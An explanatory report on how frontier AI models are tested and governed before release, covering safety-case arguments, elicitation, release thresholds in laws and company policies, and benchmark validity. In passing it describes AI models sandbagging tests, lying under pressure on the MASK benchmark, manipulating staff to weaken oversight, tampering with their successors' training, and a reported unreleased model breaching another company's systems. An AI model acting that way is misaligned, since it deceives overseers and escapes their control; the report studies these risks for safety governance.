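# Evidence of AI safety before release: benchmarks, verification tools and rules

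## What has to be shown before a model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A handful of companies train such models on very large amounts of text and other data, shape their behaviour with further training, and then release them as a service on the company's own computers or as a file of weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that anyone can download and run. The same model may write software, answer questions in chemistry and operate a web browser, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. Before release, developers and governments want evidence about whether the model could help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, or act in ways that escape human control, because these outcomes would be grave.

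Someone therefore has to judge whether a model is safe enough, and that is usually the developer, following rules it wrote itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated such rules in 2025. The rules set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which they require extra safeguards or forbid release. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, restricting who has access, or monitoring use. Some companies stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes, while others set a series of rising thresholds, each with its own set of safeguards.

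Testers often use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, run on many models so that people can compare them. Benchmarks began as a way to track progress, so a high score was a good sign, but in safety work it can be a bad one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which one might judge less safe than the far weaker GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not produce a weapon design.

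A model's capability is what it can do when testers make it perform as well as possible. Its conduct, which researchers also call "propensity", is what it tends to do of its own accord in a given situation. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. A model that can break into a server may never try to, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that completing a task in a test reveals little about when a system will attempt it.

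### Three claims a developer can make

Developers have three main ways to argue that a model will not cause a particular harm. They can argue that the model cannot do the dangerous thing (inability), that it could but safeguards prevent it (control), or that it will not do it even though it could (trustworthiness). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these with a diamond that is safe from a robber who is an infant, is in jail, or does not steal. The paper adds a fourth argument, deference, for a future in which people rely on the word of credible AI advisers.

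An inability claim has to hold even with every safeguard removed. Testers rarely have a model attempt the dangerous act itself, such as building a bioweapon, because the test could cause real harm. They devise proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not do the real one, and then try hard to make the model succeed. This effort, called elicitation, uses prompts, tools, training and computing time to bring out the model's best performance. It matters because one success proves that a model can do a task, while a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly, gave it too few tools, or trained it on demonstrations of a method that did not suit it. The claim must also remain true in the months after release, when users will attach new software to the model and find better ways of using it. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, which testers can establish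 by showing that the model also fails easier versions of the dangerous task.

A developer making a control claim accepts that the model has the dangerous ability and tests it with its safeguards switched on. A red team, a group of people paid to attack the system, acts as malicious users or as a model trying to get round its own restrictions, and looks for the best available strategy. If the red team is unskilled, the test is weak evidence that the safeguards work. The claim also requires the weights to stay secret, because anyone who has them can run the model without the filters and monitoring. A developer that publishes its weights can therefore no longer rely on most of this argument.

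Showing that a model is trustworthy requires observing its behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, but release brings new ones. Users as a group will put more effort into misusing a model than any team of testers did, and some inputs that set off terrible behaviour may be so rare that no test includes them. A sufficiently capable model might also behave well because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think that ruling this out will probably take fundamental research.

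The three claims overlap somewhat. Refusal training is a safeguard, but a model that reliably refuses is also behaving as intended, and Clymer and colleagues count resistance to manipulative prompts under trustworthiness. Still, distinguishing the claims helps a reader know which evidence to ask for, and a developer can go badly wrong by using evidence for one to support another, such as citing a model's refusal in a test to show that it is unable to do the task.

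In practice, release rules have relied on inability and control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy at the time, under which the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from the policy's thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. Neither route depends on the model being trustworthy. But inability and control both assume that the model's abilities stay below some level, and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) expects both to fail eventually as systems advance. Release decisions would then depend on trustworthiness, the claim with the least developed evidence.

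### From a test score to a decision

The example below shows the steps between a test and a release. It is invented, including the numbers, but it follows the outline for cyber risk in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024).

A developer worries that its new model could help someone with technical training but no hacking experience find and exploit flaws in a water utility's software. It picks this scenario because it believes this is among the easiest routes to serious harm. If the model cannot help with this, it probably cannot help with anything harder. But the developer may not know the easiest route, because governments keep some attack methods secret and others may not have been discovered yet.

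The developer assembles 40 capture-the-flag challenges. In each, the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag", so scoring is automatic. Goemans and colleagues warn that a company eager to release has a reason to choose tasks its model does badly on. Even honestly chosen tasks may not show how the model would do against a real network, which, unlike a challenge, may have no way in.

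The developer also needs human scores for comparison. Technical non-experts with a search engine solve 6 of the 40 tasks on average, and apprentices in computer security solve 20. The developer sets the threshold at 16. The four-task margin below the apprentices' score is a guess about how much the test might understate a model's ability. The baselines are also uncertain, because volunteers in a study do not have a criminal's patience or motives.

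With ordinary prompts, the model solves 11 challenges. The developer then gives it better tools, more attempts and extra training on similar problems, and it solves 19. The model would have passed with 11 but fails with 19, so a score means little without an account of how the developer elicited it. Even 19 could be too low. Other people may have better methods that they keep private, and a hostile state may have a private collection of software flaws to train on. The model might also be sandbagging (performing below its ability on a test), perhaps to avoid restrictions. Goemans and colleagues treated this as hypothetical in 2024, but researchers have since seen it in experiments.

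Next comes the step that is easiest to overlook, from "solved 19 of these 40 challenges" to "could raise a non-expert to roughly an apprentice's level". Two properties of the test decide whether it holds. Reliability is consistency: a reliable test gives about the same result when someone repeats it, or when a different person marks it. If the model solves 19 challenges on Monday and 9 on Tuesday, neither number supports much. Automatic scoring helps here. Where people have to judge whether an answer is harmful, getting them to agree is a problem in its own right, and one that the benchmark builders interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) raise. (Engineers also speak of a reliable AI system, meaning one that consistently does its job, which is a separate matter.)

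Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Suppose solutions to half the challenges were on the internet before training. The model might solve 19 every time, which is perfectly reliable, but the test would be measuring memory. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) breaks construct validity into more specific checks, including whether the test resembles the real setting, predicts later performance, and agrees with other tests of the same ability. Researchers often skip these checks and, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), mostly report benchmark results as if a score and a capability were the same thing. To address this, *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) starts by stating the claim explicitly and deciding what it is about. Testers can directly observe whether a model "solves these challenges", but they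 can only infer whether it "has an apprentice's skill".

Nineteen is above 16, so the developer drops its inability claim and turns to safeguards. It trains the model to refuse requests for working attacks, adds a filter that blocks them, and monitors accounts for suspicious patterns. A red team then spends two weeks trying to get the model's help with the same 40 challenges and succeeds on 4. The safeguards may be good, or the test may have been too short, the red team too small, or a technique that bypasses all the safeguards may remain undiscovered.

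A test score does not measure the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. For an attack on a water utility, for example, it depends on how many people want to attack, how well the utility defends itself and how quickly the developer would notice. Ziosi and colleagues stress that capability tests measure none of these factors. Goemans and colleagues thought it more honest to describe the acceptable level of cyber risk in words than to attach a number nobody could calculate reliably. Several risks that are each tolerable may also be intolerable together.

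The developer finally decides to offer the model as a service and keep the weights private, so that it can withdraw the model if its judgment proves wrong. To make that decision, the developer has to weigh benefits against harms, which test results cannot settle. Under the Anthropic policy quoted above, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decision and then informed the board. People in such posts are also responsible for revenue. If they had found the remaining risk too high, they would have needed to add safeguards and assess the risk again, or hold the model back.

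### False alarms and misses

A release test can produce a false alarm, where it indicates danger in a model that is safe enough, or a miss, where it clears a dangerous model. Moving a test's threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better test. If the developer in the example had set the threshold at 12 challenges instead of 16, the test would have caught more dangerous models but also held up more harmless ones.

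False alarms and missed dangers differ in how much harm they do and who is harmed. A false alarm delays the developer's release and reduces its sales. It also keeps the model from legitimate users, such as security staff looking for flaws in their own systems. Most of that harm is recoverable, because the developer can test again and release later. A missed danger mainly harms outsiders, and the harm may be permanent, especially if the weights are already public.

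Let *p* be the probability, given the test results, that a model is dangerous. Let *F* be the loss from holding back a harmless model and *M* the loss from releasing a dangerous one. Holding back is the better choice when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when *p* is larger than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If *M* is 99 times *F*, the developer should hold back at any probability above 1 percent. If the developer would bear only a tenth of *M* and considers only its own losses, its threshold rises to about 9 percent. Two parties with the same test results can therefore agree on the probability of danger and still disagree about release.

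Nobody knows *M* precisely, so the formula cannot settle a real case, but it does explain why "the test found nothing" is often too weak a ground for release. A clean result has to push *p* below a low bar. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that, for very rare harms, no ordinary benchmark of practical size can supply that much evidence. Several companies acted on similar reasoning in 2025, accepting a possible false alarm to avoid a possible miss. Bengio and colleagues report that they released new models with additional safeguards after testing "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

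A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), it too starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise.

### Two meanings of "verifiable"

People who call for verifiable evidence of AI safety may mean that outsiders should be able to check a claim. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that people can support or challenge with evidence and arguments. "Our model solved 19 of 40 challenges" is verifiable if an outsider can obtain the model, the challenges and the settings, and rerun the test. The result will usually be a degree of confidence in the claim.

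The other meaning comes from computer science, where formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a system meets a precise specification. The result is certain if the proof's assumptions hold. In the invented case, engineers might prove that the monitoring software records every request before the model's answer is sent out. They could not currently prove that the model never helps an attacker, partly because nobody has precisely defined "helps an attacker".

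"Verified" can mean that a claim has been proved or that outsiders can check it, and either can be true without the other. If a company has a valid proof but keeps it private, outsiders have only its word. Outsiders may also be able to inspect all the evidence for a claim that is still only probable, as most claims about frontier models are. Confusing the two meanings does harm when a developer advertises a "verified" model and readers mistake a checked test score for a guarantee.

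### Who does the testing

Three groups test frontier models. Developers test their models throughout training and before release. Government institutes also test them, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST. The third group is third-party assessors, which are organisations outside the developer that test a model or check the developer's safety claims.

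Most of the evidence nonetheless comes from the developer. It has the model months before anyone else, along with the training data, internal test results and a record of safety problems found during development. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed, so outsiders mostly work with what is public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers who give outsiders more access do so under private contracts, and can strongly influence when they test, what they test and what they publish. It describes the alternative to independent scrutiny as companies "checking their own homework". Developers' results may still be accurate, but a reader often cannot tell how hard the developer tried to elicit the model's abilities, or whether it left out an unwelcome result.

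Shared methods would make such results easier to judge, but they are at an early stage. When CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover attacks on safeguards or the interpretation of results.

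## Which capabilities the rules say must be tested

The developer in the invented example chose which danger to test for. Real developers have somewhat less freedom, because laws and their own published policies name certain dangers in advance. Most of these documents do little more than name an outcome, such as help with a biological weapon, and the developer still chooses the tests and judges the results.

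The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models for "systemic risks", and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) describes how companies that sign it can do so. In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets up a voluntary federal review. China already requires tests of chatbots' answers and plans broader standards.

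The companies can change their policies at any time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, from July 2026, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, from April 2025, but in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is at version 3.1, from April 2026. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

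| Rule or policy | Dangers it lists | What triggers action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN attacks, loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and any other systemic risk the company identifies | A level of risk that the company has defined as unacceptable | The company, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; escape from the control of developer or user | Thresholds that the company sets and publishes | The company; the state can sue if it breaks its own framework |
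| New York, RAISE Act | Largely California's list | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California's list | As in California | The company, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability only | Results on a classified benchmark | The Director of the National Security Agency; companies take part voluntarily |
| China | Unlawful or harmful content; wider standards planned | Fixed pass rates on test questions | The provider, which files its results with the authorities |
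| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, automated research | Thresholds in words, plus a doubling in the pace of AI progress | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | "High" or "Critical" capability | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
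| Google, version 3.1 | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | "Tracked" or "Critical" capability levels, with earlier alert thresholds | Internal governance bodies |

### What the laws ask for

A company that signs the EU Code must assess every model the Code covers for the risks of CBRN attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

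Of these documents, the Code also sets the strictest requirements for how tests are done. Companies must use methods at least as good as the state of the art, elicit the model's abilities as strongly as a realistic attacker would, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Independent evaluators must also take part, unless the company has already shown a comparable model to be safe or cannot find anyone qualified. But the Code does not set the level of capability that is too dangerous, and each company defines its own risk tiers. After release, companies must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm.

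California's law covers any foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds and test for them, and a summary of the results when they release a new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

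SB 53 does not prescribe any particular test or forbid the release of a model that does badly on one. But it requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, which gives voluntary promises some legal force. This may be one reason companies keep their legal documents separate from their more ambitious policies. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover California's law and the EU Code, and Anthropic's policy also leaves statutory definitions to other documents.

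New York follows the Californian text closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could still find that a company ran every test it promised, even if the auditor thought the tests were poor.

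China's binding rules have so far focused on content. A technical standard for generative AI services lists 31 risks, including politically forbidden material, discrimination and inaccuracy. Guidance from September 2025, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, also lists loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, but does not require testing for them. That could change, because in November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*.

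### How the executive order works

Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities but, unusually, gives the key judgment to someone outside the company. As a first step, the departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security had until August 1 to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities", working through the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

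The Director of the NSA then determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The order does not define that term or specify how much cyber capability a model must have to qualify, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the definition to emerge within the classified process. Agencies share the results with the developer only "as appropriate", and they have no deadline for replying. A developer therefore has little basis for contesting a designation.

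Developers who take part can ask whether a model still in development would qualify and, if it does, give the government access to it for up to 30 days. They can also help the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which receive the model early. The 30 days come before these partners receive the model, so the public release may be considerably later. Wilson Sonsini notes that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days.

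The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Developers may also have a reason not to join, since Wilson Sonsini considers a designated model a strong candidate for export controls. But taking part may bring closer cooperation on security with defence and civilian agencies.

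The order has no equivalent for biological or chemical weapons, although DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026) suggests that similar arrangements could follow in those fields. It also does not cover outside auditors, which a separate White House accord addressed in September.

### Where the lists agree

The EU, the three American states and all three companies list chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI explains most clearly why a danger belongs on such a list. It tracks a capability only if testers can measure it and there is a plausible route from it to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible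 to remedy. The ability to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen plausibly meets all five conditions.

Companies that agree about the danger can still set different thresholds, so they could get the same results from the same tests and reach different verdicts. OpenAI's High level covers models that could help people with basic technical training create known threats. Anthropic's first threshold is similar, but it applies only to weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For novel weapons, OpenAI considers whether a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process without human help. Anthropic considers whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need to recruit.

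Cyberattack is almost as widely accepted as a capability to test, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it. One can defend the omission by arguing that the policy covers only the most extreme harms, such as existential threats, and that cyber skills also help defenders. The case for including it seems stronger. OpenAI reasons that a model that can bypass monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running software) could compromise the developer's ability to manage every other risk.

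Nuclear weapons are on the EU's, California's and Google's lists, but in 2025 OpenAI moved them to a set of "research categories", which it studies but does not track in the same way. Its reasons were that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so a company cannot study the whole problem, and that building a bomb also requires fissile material and specialised equipment. But OpenAI also expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones. The difficulty of testing is a better reason to bring in a government laboratory than to stop requiring a test.

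### The disputed dangers

The clearest disagreement is over manipulation. The EU and Google include it among the capabilities to test, whereas OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025. OpenAI argued that the category did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It continued to study persuasion and to ban the use of its products for political campaigning. Its argument has some merit, because persuasion depends heavily on the audience and a laboratory test may reveal little about an election.

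However, manipulation can hardly qualify under OpenAI's criteria, because harm that spreads through millions of conversations may never be immediate, even if the total is large. Manipulation could also affect the other dangers. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* considers a model that manipulates its developer's employees to weaken their oversight, which would take only a few successes. A usage policy does not measure that ability. Companies that sign the EU Code must still assess manipulation, even if they remove it from their voluntary policies.

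People disagree less about how serious the harm from loss of control would be than about whether anyone can test for it. Anthropic's threshold covers systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage. For now, the company expects this to matter mostly inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. Google has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. OpenAI treats long-range autonomy, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards as research categories, because it did not consider the threat models for autonomy and self-replication mature enough.

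A capability threshold gives a company a fixed point at which it must look for the risk of losing control of a model. A further objection is that a threshold captures only part of the danger, because this risk also depends on the model's conduct. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training runs in which models used tools. The episode makes it harder to argue that this risk can wait for better theory, or that testing just before release is early enough.

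All three companies list automated AI research. The American state laws do not list it as a danger in its own right, and the EU Code treats it as a capability that can contribute to other risks. The main argument for including it is that if models greatly speed up the development of their successors, new dangers could arrive faster than anyone can test for them. Anthropic expects that all the other threats on its list could then develop very quickly.

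One argument against listing this capability is that faster research harms nobody by itself and may produce better medicines or safeguards. The speedup is also hard to measure, because a company must separate the contribution of its models from that of new staff and additional computing power, and most of the relevant information is inside the company. Google accepts this and may use records of its own progress as evidence in addition to tests. That is reasonable, since few outsiders will put more effort into speeding up AI research than Google does, but an outside assessor must then rely on Google's records. On balance, the capability seems worth listing, because there may be little time left to respond once its effects are obvious.

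### Thresholds in words and in numbers

Most capability thresholds are defined in words, and the decision about OpenAI's Astra model shows how a company applies them. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

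OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this test, Astra far outperformed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

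OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. The evidence is strong, but no score was decisive, and a browser and an operating system may not count as "many" critical systems. A company more eager to avoid the designation could have concluded from the same results that Astra had not reached that level.

The framework's rules on how OpenAI must respond were also open to interpretation. OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, said that the company had not yet worked out that standard and that the framework contained very little about the tests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until August 28, while smaller-scale work continued. On September 1 it declared the new safeguards sufficient,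 and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later.

Companies may also mean different things when they say they have tested a model against a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that only seven of twelve company policies addressed elicitation, which determined whether the model passed or failed in the invented example.

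The rules rarely let a test score trigger action by itself, although a number would leave less room for argument. The numbers they more often contain don't measure what a model can do. The 10<sup>26</sup> operations in California's law determine which developers it covers, and the 50 deaths describe how bad an outcome must be.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, adopted such a rule in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It used MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes, puts pressure on it to say something else, and counts how often it lies. As a safeguard against loss of control, xAI required a dishonesty rate below one in two. Its model cards reported 43 percent for Grok 4 and 49 percent for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, so the newer model was less honest and still passed. An outsider can check a rule like this, but a limit that permits lying in almost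 half of the cases offers little protection. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, and the rule is safer to cite as an example than as current policy.

China's standard for generative AI services is stricter about its own subject, the content of a model's answers. At least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The last limit stops a model from passing by refusing everything. Scoring is feasible because the standard tests only what appears in the answers, which is much easier to mark than whether a model could help a team design a new pathogen.

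Testers also cannot measure some quantities as precisely as the rules require. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a safety buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale. The company had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). The current threshold for AI research raises a similar problem. Anthropic considers it met if the company observes or expects progress in AI at double the normal rate, and if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). To apply the threshold, someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

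OpenAI gives numbers a smaller role. It sets "indicative thresholds" on automated tests in advance, and a model that crosses one may be investigated further before people make the final judgment. This seems sensible, provided that the company publishes both the thresholds and its reasons for departing from them. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later plan for companies to share a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Together with other tests, it would help decide when a developer must demonstrate adequate safeguards. Perplexity tracks general progress rather than any particular danger, and the proposal leaves the exact threshold open.

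### Why Anthropic gave up fixed commitments

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to put safeguards in place at each capability threshold, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 keeps thresholds but separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company no longer promises to follow the recommendations on its own. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models, and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

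Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses influence over the result. Its second reason is that it could not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be adequate. It had already run into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. In a note of February 10, it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective assessments than it would like.

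The second argument is persuasive about the tests, since a company should not base a release decision on a benchmark it no longer trusts. But the argument about competition justifies continuing despite high risk because others would continue anyway. If every developer reasons this way, nobody stops. Anthropic has added some protection against this. When a comparison with competitors' risks plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case for safety.

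When the new version appeared, Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that, without clear thresholds, danger could build up slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic concedes in the policy that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. The company issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. Anthropic described the first of these changes as a clarification. Still, outsiders will find it hard to hold a company to a threshold that the company can redefine as its models approach it.

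*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold for AI research. It based this on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had placed that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one is about the company's expected progress and the other is about a single model. The difference affects outside scrutiny because the policy requires external review only when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold, or when the Trust asks for a review.

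## Automated benchmarks: what the scores measure

When a threshold is written in words, the company has to decide which test results would meet it. Many of those results come from automated benchmarks, which are cheap enough to run on every new version and easy for other people to repeat. But a score helps someone decide on a release only if the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what its name suggests.

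*Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, to see how well the benchmark developers had checked what their scores measure. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them down with keywords and a language model, and gave the remaining papers to 29 specialists. The specialists recorded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its conclusions.

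Most of the papers (78 percent) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, "harmlessness" being a typical example. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 percent of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16 percent used error estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

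Some benchmark builders also used whatever questions were easy to obtain, which can distort a test in ways that are hard to notice. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Two specialists read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate. The review also judged the papers rather than the benchmarks themselves, and a poorly argued paper may still contain a good test. To find out whether it does, someone has to run the benchmarks and compare the results.

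### Do tests of the same thing agree?

Psychologists have long tested for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as extraversion, and two of the checks they use on those tests also apply to benchmarks. The first is convergent validity, which means that tests of the same thing rank models similarly, and the second is discriminant validity, which means that tests of different things rank them differently.

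The table ranks five hypothetical models on two tests of whether they refuse harmful requests and one test of reasoning, with 1 as the best rank.

| Model | Refusal test 1 | Refusal test 2 | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* models and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. For the two refusal tests, the squared differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For either refusal test and the reasoning test, the squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = −0.3. The two refusal tests therefore rank the models similarly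 to each other but not to the reasoning test, as they should.

If the second refusal test had instead ranked the models in the same order as the reasoning test, that would suggest it measures reasoning. But five models are too few for a firm conclusion, because two random rankings of five models have a correlation of 0.8 or more about once in 15 tries. The correlation also reflects only the order of the models, so the model that ranks first on both refusal tests might still help with half of all harmful requests.

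*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied both checks to 56 benchmarks, using 53 models from 31 model families. Seventeen of the benchmarks covered four capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as refusal, bias and privacy. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the average ones, and four on which answer formatting had distorted the rankings.

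Two benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, usually ranked the models in a similar order. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they agreed with one another, so the separate labels may not mean much. Summarisation was the only one of the four capabilities whose benchmarks ranked the models differently from the rest.

Many pairs of safety benchmarks on the same concept, such as refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, had correlations near or below zero, so a high score on one did not predict a high score on the other. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared a statistical model that gave each AI model one underlying ability with one that gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. If the two benchmarks measured the same thing, using separate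 abilities should improve predictions only slightly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it improved predictions by 0.012 for capability benchmarks on the same concept and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks on the same concept.

Researchers introduced over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that turn down harmless requests, which refusal benchmarks cannot do. The two kinds of benchmark behaved as intended, and models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on over-refusal. A developer that reports only refusal scores may therefore be advertising a model that refuses too much.

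A shared answer format, such as multiple choice or free text marked by a language model, was about twice as important as a shared concept in predicting how closely two benchmarks would agree. A multiple-choice refusal test agreed more closely with other multiple-choice tests than with other refusal tests.

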